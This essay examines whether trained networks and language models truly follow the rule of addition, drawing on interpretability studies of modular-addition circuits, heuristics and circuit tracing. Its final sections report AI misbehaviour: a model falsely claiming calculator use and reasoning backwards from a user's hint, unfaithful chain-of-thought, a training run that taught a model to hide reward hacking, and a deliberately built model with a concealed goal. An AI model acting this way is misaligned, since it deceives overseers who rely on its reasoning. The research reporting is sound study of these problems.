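Addition is a good extended example because the rule is exact and researchers have taken apart several trained networks that add. The philosopher Saul Kripke also used it to pose a famous sceptical problem. People have only ever added finitely many pairs of numbers, so everything they have done fits both addition and some strange operation that differs from it on pairs nobody has tried. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a teacher of a class on philosophy and AI, concludes that exam scores are poor evidence that a person or a language model follows a rule, and recommends examining the process that produces the answers.

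Addition modulo a number avoids the problem of untried cases because it has finitely many inputs. Modulo 12, the numbers run from 0 to 11, and we subtract 12 from any total of 12 or more, so 10 + 3 = 1, as on a clock. A tester can try all 144 pairs, and a network that gets them all right fits the rule completely, but the test doesn't show how the network gets its answers.

### Adding by rotation

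In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with a single block to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. They concluded that it adds by rotating points around circles.

For example, on a clock face numbered 0 to 11, the numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is.

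The network has no angles to add directly. It represents each point by two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle, and has to work out the coordinates of the combined angle. Two standard identities give them:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87), and those of 3 are (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The resulting point, (0.87, 0.5), is at 30°.

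The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the combined point. In this example, 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

For addition modulo P, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/P. The frequency k is the number of times the numbers 0 to P − 1 go round the circle. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores from the five circles.

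With only one circle, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At frequency 14, a step of eight numbers covers 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. That wrong answer scores much lower on some of the other circles. If all five circles count equally, it totals about 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed repeating patterns in the weights and activations. Of the 512 units in the MLP stage, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency. Ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, accounted for nearly everything the final weights used from this stage. They then tested whether the network depended on these directions. The table gives the network's error, which is close to zero when the right answer gets a probability close to 1. Guessing evenly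 among the 113 answers would give an error of 4.73.

| What the experimenters did | Error |
|---|---|
| Left the network alone | 0.00000024 |
| Kept only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Removed only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the ten directions halved the error, so the rest of the activity contributed only a little noise. Removing the ten directions made the network worse than a uniform guess, so it had no backup way to produce the answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also did substantial damage, while removing any other frequency did none. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) repeats this kind of test on other small networks and also finds that a few frequencies are both sufficient and necessary for the networks' solutions.

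This is strong evidence that waves at these frequencies guide the network's answers. The evidence is weaker for the middle step, in which the network combines the two rotations. The activations after this step closely match the trigonometric identities, but another method of combining the points might produce similar ones.

### From memorised answers to a general procedure

Early in training, the same network memorised the training pairs, getting all of them right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose abruptly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

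Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

| Epochs | Training pairs | Other pairs | Key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | become right | stay wrong | not yet in use |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stay right | stay mostly wrong | removing them does more and more harm |
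| 9,400 to 14,000 | stay right | become right | the network relies on them as memorised answers fade |

The networks made the change only when trained with weight decay or some similar restraint. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights during training. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it once both give the right answers.

During the middle period, the network's answers to the roughly 3,800 training pairs stayed the same, but the way it produced them changed. At epoch 1,400 it recalled the answers from memory, like the calendar table, and at epoch 14,000 it worked them out by rotation, like the calendar calculation. In between, memory and rotation both contributed. A test on held-out pairs would not have revealed this change, because the new procedure was well developed before the network's answers to those pairs improved.

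He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the frequencies arise in an even simpler network. They prove that, of the several frequencies present in each unit during training, the one with the largest starting strength and the best alignment between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. The random starting weights therefore determine which circles the network ends up using.

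### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also differ in how they combine the points. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets the network vary how much each input counts. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the network with ordinary attention used the rotation method, which they call the clock.

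They argue that the other network used a method they call the pizza, which starts by averaging the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add to 1, lies at 195°, at a distance of 0.97. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every pair that adds to 1 has its midpoint on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network then has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, and the area around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

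To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Twice 15° is 30°, the position of 1, and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same position. An approximate formula for this is:

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

At 15° it gives 0.71, while the true value is 0.87. Real networks combine more terms. Two units that replace negative totals with zero can together compute an absolute value, because one passes on positive numbers and the other passes on negative numbers with the sign reversed. The pizza method therefore doesn't need to multiply the two inputs together, whereas the clock method needs that multiplication and ordinary attention makes it possible.

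Writing w for 2πk/P, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which is irrelevant to their sum. The table gives the score of the right answer for three pairs that add up to 2 on the 12-hour clock.

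| Pair | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every line passes through the centre, so the pizza method can't determine their sum. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network handles these pairs by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

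Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. One measure, distance irrelevance, is 0 if the right answer's score depends only on how far apart the inputs are, and close to 1 if the distance makes no difference. Another, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each input's position. Moving either point has the same effect if the network uses only the midpoint, but if it multiplies the points' coordinates, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The researchers also removed everything except three circles from the network's representation of the numbers.

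| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle, the fixed-attention network was right 32.8% of the time and always failed on pairs a certain distance apart. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores from one circle, and the clock formula for 75%.

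The two networks are like Quine's Danish schoolboys as long as an observer sees only their final answers. But their full scores differ, so they also differ in behaviour. Distance irrelevance can be measured from the scores alone, so it is one of the further dispositions that Quine wanted.

There are other possibilities besides the clock and the pizza. Zhong and colleagues trained many more networks with different mixtures of ordinary and fixed attention. Among the networks that used circles, the measurements shifted quite sharply from pizza-like to clock-like as the share of ordinary attention increased. But only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

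Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different procedures in practice. They trained hundreds of networks and also examined the two that Zhong and colleagues had published. A clock should place the combined points on the edge of a circle before they reach the MLP units. In both published networks, including the "clock", the points instead filled a disc, as midpoints do. The researchers also prove that the clock's arrangement cannot arise if each unit adds a wave for one input to a wave for the other and the waves meet certain symmetry conditions. Their trained networks appeared to satisfy these conditions.

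This is good evidence against the claim that attention multiplies the inputs in the "clock" network. But the two networks may still differ if their first steps are alike, because something later may make one much more sensitive to distance than the other. An interchange intervention could help show what the state after attention carries. Replacing the state for 5 and 9 with the state for 4 and 10 should leave the score for 2 unchanged if the state carries only the sum, but lower the score if it carries the midpoint.

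Both sides agree that these networks place numbers on circles and produce waves that depend on the sum. The evidence supports the general claim that a rotation procedure guides the networks that do this, but it does not settle whether the procedure has two distinct versions.

### Heuristics in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on how they add into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics, or rules of thumb.

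The main evidence for heuristics comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found which parts of each model mattered by replacing activations with those from other problems. In the smaller Llama model, the 200 most important MLP units in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of its performance.

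Many of these units responded to a narrow numerical pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to numbers in a certain range, or to results with a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics". Each unit slightly raises the scores of some answers, and the right answer gets the most of these increases. Suppose one unit raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180, another those between 130 and 165, a third those that are even, and a fourth those ending in 8. The right answer to 226 − 68 is 158, which fits all four patterns, while 168 fits three and 159 fits two.

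The researchers labeled a unit with a heuristic if the problems that most activated the unit overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic covered. They could label 91% of the important units. An overlap shows only that a heuristic fits a unit, so they also disabled all the units with a given label. Accuracy on the problems the heuristic covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. When they instead disabled units from several heuristics that applied to a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, disabling 25 such units per layer brought it close to zero.

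Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced. They examined Pythia at intervals during training, starting from step 23,000 of 143,000, when it could already do arithmetic reasonably well. They found no sign of another method. The heuristics built up gradually, and those that lasted until the end already accounted for most of the model's correct answers. So nothing like the change from memory to rotation happened after that point, though it could have happened before.

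These experiments support the claim that many partial rules guide the models. They are evidence against the models storing a separate memory for each problem, because one unit affects many problems. But they don't show whether the units also work together in a more organised way.

### Trigonometry in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more organisation. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. These are fairly small models from 2021 to 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

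In these models, each number has a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a helix because a point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a spiral. The sum 37 + 45 shows how a model could use the circles to add.

| Circle repeats every | Position of 37 | Position of 45 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
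| 2 numbers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 numbers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 numbers | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 numbers | 37 | 45 | 82 |

The largest circle could in principle identify 82 on its own, but 81 and 83 would both score 0.998 on it. The smaller circles separate 82 from 81 and 83, since 82 is even and ends in 2.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum and replaced its state for the first number with a helix calculated for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. Copying over the complete state for the new number raised it by 8.34, and the helix, which has only nine components, raised it by 7.21. A curve made of powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not work, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success.

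Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together at the last symbol of the problem. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. The evidence for the middle stage is again indirect, because they could not isolate the calculation that combines the helices. They note that Nanda and colleagues had not managed this in the small network either. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and suggest that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses.

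Circles alone are weak evidence of any particular procedure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that such repeating patterns appear in the number representations of very different language models, but that models with similar patterns can differ fundamentally in how they are organised. It also finds that networks trained to add numbers written as single symbols can learn several strategies.

### Whether the two findings conflict

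Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and to a large extent they seem to be describing the same units. A unit that responds whenever the sum ends in 8 responds once every ten numbers, which is a wave with a period of 10. A unit that responds to even results has a period of 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 can be part of a wave with a much longer period. Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like features only part of the mechanism.

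*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds to this overlap by finding single units in Llama 3.1 8B for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. Earlier work had found features with the same roles in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The 2026 paper notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already described such units.

The two accounts still differ on how the units work together. If the trigonometric account is right, the units jointly produce a state that represents the sum, and later layers use it. If the models have only a bag of heuristics, each unit can on its own make answers more or less likely, and no such state is needed.

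Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this point in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Although it represents the months in a circle, it does not add modulo 12 by moving round that circle.

They used distributed alignment search to find the part of the model's state that carried the result. When they moved this part from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It never answered with a month. This part of the state also differed between sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. When they moved it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The circle of months did not reappear at the last word of the question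 until several layers after the addition. The addition therefore doesn't seem to rely on the circle, even though the model has one and addition modulo 12 fits the correct answers.

Some of the model's mistakes also fit this account. For example, it gave a wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. Moving the state from questions of this sort into an addition problem still produced the right sum (in this example, 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to find the month.

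Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP units. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other units in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the units that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. The 28 units formed groups that responded with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the units in each group together set the sum's position on one circle. Each unit is narrow, as the heuristic account requires, but together they produce a state that represents the sum, as the trigonometric account requires.

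To change the model's answers by adjusting the circles directly, Feucht and colleagues had to make the adjustment ten times as large as the model's normal signal. They think the circles alone may not fully control what happens later. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used another method and found only some of the same units. It ranks units by their estimated influence on the answer, and its top 40 included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had found for weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition.

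Still, the evidence supports the view that Llama-3.1-8B does more than fit the rule for addition, at least for fairly small sums. The model has an internal state that represents the sum, it uses that state for several kinds of question, and replacing the state usually changes the answer as addition requires. The same conclusion is plausible for GPT-J and Pythia, but nobody has tested it as directly. Nikankin and colleagues also studied multiplication and division, for which there is good evidence of partial rules but much less of a single procedure.

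### Longer sums

All these experiments used numbers that the model reads as single symbols. A longer sum takes several symbols, so the model has to carry from one part of the answer to the next. When models make mistakes in such sums, a digit is often off by one. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an explanation by Wen and colleagues, in which the model represents the carry as a continuous signal that noise sometimes pushes over the boundary between digits. In 47 + 52, for example, the last digits add up to 9, just short of a carry, so a signal slightly too high could turn 99 into 109.

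*The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses such errors to infer the model's internal carry. It takes a digit that is one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry, and a digit that is one too high as a sign that the model added a false one. This assumes that the model added the digits correctly, which the study checks separately. The pattern makes it unlikely that the model memorised each long sum, since a failure of memory could produce any wrong digit. But a model that estimated the total without carrying could also be off by one, so the errors alone don't establish that a carrying procedure guides the model studied.

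### Whether many partial rules can amount to one

A network that adds by using a collection of heuristics may still be guided by a rule, because a procedure can include many narrow pieces. Children who learn to add in columns memorise the sums of single digits, such as 7 + 5 = 12, and each of these facts is useful only when those digits occur. The children are still following a procedure, because they use the same facts in every column and connect one column with the next by carrying.

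The individual units don't have to be accurate either. He and colleagues studied a network with 512 hidden units that adds modulo 23. Each unit follows one frequency and gives a noisy signal, and no single unit computes the sum. But the units' waves are evenly shifted from one another, and He and colleagues prove that this makes their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. A list of what each unit responds to wouldn't explain why the network is reliable.

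Whether a model is guided by addition depends on how its parts are connected. Suppose a model has separate units for the range of a sum, its last digit and whether it is even, and each unit affects the answer independently. If an experimenter makes the last-digit unit favour 9 instead of 8, the other units don't change, so the evenness unit still favours an even answer while the last-digit unit favours an odd one. Only the partial rules guide this model, although their combined effect fits addition. If a model instead has a state for the sum, replacing 158 with 159 in that state should change the last digit, the evenness and anything else that depends on the sum.

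Llama-3.1-8B falls between these cases, because its state for the sum consists of several circles that an experimenter can change separately. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two units for odd and even, the model became more likely to choose a number next to the right one. The circles can still form a single state for the sum, just as the digits of 158 represent a single number even though someone could change them one at a time. Later layers use the circles together, as a reader uses the digits, so it is reasonable to say that addition, and not just a set of partial rules, guides the model.

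The rule that guides the model may still be narrower than addition. When Feucht and colleagues moved the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in questions about months, because the sums are always small. If so, the state specifies only the last two digits of the sum. Addition and addition modulo 100 give the same result for every question about months, as in the cases Kripke described, but the internal state fits addition modulo 100 better.

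## When a language model states the rule

Quine's strict sense of guidance also requires that a system know its rule and be able to state it. A language model can state almost any rule of grammar or arithmetic, but it learned to do so by predicting text, so its statement may come from textbooks in its training data and be unrelated to how it produces its own answers.

A rule may be stated in the user's prompt, in what the model writes while working towards an answer, or in the explanation it gives when someone later asks how it reached that answer. In the first two cases, the stated rule is part of the model's input when it answers, so it could be among the causes of the answer. A later explanation cannot have caused the answer and can only describe, correctly or not, what happened.

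### A rule written in the prompt

A model with a rule in its prompt is like a Danish schoolboy with his textbook open. It can easily meet the requirement of stating the rule by copying it out. The prompt also supplies the stored representation that Hahn and Chater required, provided the representation affects what the model does. This is uncertain because prompts often contain worked examples too, and the model may be relying on those instead.

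Networks can pick up a rule from examples alone. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank used 64 items, each combining two features with eight possible values. In one version of the task, a single feature determined an item's category. The network received 32 labelled items in its input and had to classify the other 32 while its weights stayed fixed. A network that had practised on many similar tasks could do this without being given a rule in words, but one with no such practice could not. So if a prompt contains both a rule and examples, correct answers do not show that the rule's wording had any effect.

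An experimenter can test whether a written rule guides a language model's answers by changing the rule and keeping the examples the same. Suppose the examples label 64, 82 and 96 "yes" and 13, 27 and 35 "no". They fit both "yes if the number is above 50" and "yes if the number is even". From 1 to 99, the two rules disagree on the 25 odd numbers above 50 and the 25 even numbers up to 50. The experimenter writes one rule above the examples, tests the model on these 50 numbers, then repeats the test with the other rule. The table shows how three imaginary models might respond.

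| | Answers that fit "above 50" when the prompt gives that rule | Answers that fit "above 50" when the prompt gives "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Model guided by the wording | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Model that ignores the wording | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Model influenced by both | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

With only the first prompt, all three models would seem to follow the rule equally well. A further prompt with the examples but no rule would show which answer each model already tends to give.

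A change in the answers shows that the sentence affects them, but the word "even" might make certain labels more likely without the model applying the whole rule. To test for this, the experimenter can change one part of the rule. If "above 50" becomes "above 60", the six examples still fit, and only the labels for 51 to 60 should change. A model that passes many tests like this is guided by the rule in its prompt. The tests don't show how it compares a number with 50, and writing that procedure down would only raise the question of how the model follows it, as Carroll's Tortoise showed.

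### How a model adds 36 and 59

If researchers can find out what happened inside a model as it reached an answer, they can compare that with the explanation the model gives when asked. Anthropic did this for one sum with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it released in October 2024.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Because single units are often hard to interpret, the researchers train a large set of substitute units, called features, to reproduce what the MLP stages do. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then trace which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, on a particular prompt. The resulting diagram describes the substitute units, not the model itself. Even the largest set for Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction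 error of 21.7%. The researchers therefore treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of pathway that work in parallel when a language model adds 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the total, and the other finds its last digit.

| Pathway | What it takes from the two numbers | What it combines | What it contributes |
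|---|---|---|---|
| Size | roughly how large each number is | something near 36 and something near 60 | the total is near 92 |
| Last digit | one ends in 6, the other in 9 | 6 and 9 | the total ends in 5 |

Neither result is enough alone, but together they favour 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Ameisen and colleagues also found a pathway of intermediate precision, which narrows the estimate further.

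The features in the "combines" column work like entries in a memorised table of sums, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature received the two numbers directly and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these sums have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of those. It would then respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well as 5. Features for particular pairs, such as "6 and 9", provide the intermediate step the model needs to avoid this.

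The researchers tested the diagram by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the last-digit features of either number shut down the last-digit pathway but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Doing it to the size features had the reverse effect. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such matches.

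The table entry for 6 and 9 also matters outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model can get the publication year by adding 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The same internal state helps produce answers in very different texts, as a causal common factor should.

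### The method the model reports

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, but nothing that corresponded to the procedure Haiku reported.

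The report is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But the part about carrying seems to be false. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the result for the ones, whereas the model gets the tens from a separate estimate.

The swaps are weaker evidence against carrying than they seem, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1, so the school method predicts 98 too. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2 would be more informative, because 1 + 2 = 3 carries nothing. The school method would then give 83, since the tens are just 3 + 5, while a separate estimate near 92 would give 93. The better evidence in the published experiments is that the estimate of size mostly survived when the researchers suppressed the last-digit pathway.

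Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through changes to its weights that made its answers more accurate, so its explanation did not have to match its method. The explanation would have been poor evidence even if it had been correct, because a model that did carry would probably have given the same textbook explanation as one that didn't.

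This evidence comes from one conversation about one sum. Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased sample of successes. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model that states a suitable rule must be guided by it.

### Reports of learned preferences

Explanations of addition are common in training text. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models randomly generated preferences to test whether a model can report something it could not have read about.

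They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

score = sum of (weight × value) over the five attributes

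Suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and 70 for ceiling height, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores −36 + 14 = −22, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.6 scores −20 + 42 = 22, so he chooses the second.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices for each character and calculated which weights best explained those choices. They also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models could not see their earlier choices. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

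| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights behind the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original models and the same weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is a control. The original models had not learned the preferences, and their guesses were almost useless, so common sense does not explain the result in the second row. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to give the right weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

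A correlation of 0.54 is modest: the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. After training, they account for about 55%. Training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. That result is harder to interpret, because these existing preferences are presumably close to common sense, and a sensible guess could match them.

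Quine discussed an earlier case in which people's reports matched a measurement. For years, the psychologist Smith Stevens asked people whether one sound was twice as loud as another, and their answers were regularly related to the physical volume. The regularity impressed Quine, but he could not tell what it showed. People might have been making a uniform error about physical volume, or describing a uniform experience, which nobody could measure separately. Plunkett and colleagues can measure the models' preferences separately, by using the models' choices instead of their reports.

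However, the choices show only which weights fit. Doubling all of Macbeth's weights would leave every choice the same, and a model could also reach those choices without calculating a weighted sum. The experiment did not look for an internal state that carries the weight for ceiling height. If researchers found one, they could change it and check the effect on the choices and the reports. If both changed, the reports would depend on the state that guides the choices. If only the choices changed, the reports would depend on something else. Plunkett and colleagues leave this open, and say that the fine-tuning may have disposed the model to give accurate reports as a side effect, without any "looking inward".

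So the two studies are compatible. Haiku gave a false account of the steps it took, while the GPT models gave a fairly accurate account of which factors affected their choices and by how much. A model could describe the influence of those factors accurately without being able to describe its steps accurately.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku did not use the carrying method it reported, but it could use that method on another occasion. If a user asks it to write out each step, the line "carry the 1" becomes part of its input and can affect the next line. Many current models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before every difficult answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the ones the model actually uses.

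One way to check whether a model's written steps guide its answer is to change them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. In the sum 36 + 59, an experimenter could change "carry the 1" to "carry the 2" and let the model continue. If the written steps guide the answer, it should become 105, since 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. If the model still answers 95, it either corrected the mistake or reached the total another way. According to *Lie to Me*, a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the reasoning is structured.

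Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Haiku as it reasoned in writing, and compared problems it could solve with one it could not. For the square root of 0.64, their diagram of the model's internal computation showed it working from the square root of 64, consistent with its written reasoning. For the cosine of 23,423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The diagram showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers could not rule out one that their method missed.

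In another version of the cosine problem, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user mentioned working out the final answer by hand and getting 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Inside the model, the features for 4 and for dividing by 5 had led to 0.8. The rule Haiku followed was to divide the user's answer by 5 and present the result as the cosine, although the rule it stated was to calculate the cosine and multiply it by 5.

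The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning always ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it still found that the square root of 64 is 8 and always ended with the correct answer.

Changing a suggestion in the prompt requires no access to a model's activations, so anyone can use this test on a commercial model. If the answer changes to match the suggestion but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Plunkett and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 study of this problem, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, for the finding that written reasoning does not always reflect the factors that guide a model's output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild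 Is Not Always Faithful* finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

In the cosine problem, the model described a calculation it did not perform. A model can also describe only steps it did perform, but leave out the factor that decided between two answers. *Lie to Me* reports that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because of such omissions. Tampering with the written steps would not expose an omission, because those steps may have contributed to the answer.

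### Rules that training teaches a model not to mention

Training can weaken the connection between what a model writes and what guides it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) applied by accident to the model's written reasoning.

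Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

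The model had become more likely to take a shortcut without mentioning it, although someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it was giving up shortcuts. At the end, it still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts it took, so its reasoning had some value as evidence. But the absence of a rule from the reasoning had become much weaker evidence that the model was not using that rule.

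Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately built with a hidden goal. Its training text described supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases and penalised it for referring to them, so it did not disclose them when asked. It also began to exploit biases from the text that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, and added the extra verse to about 85% of poems.

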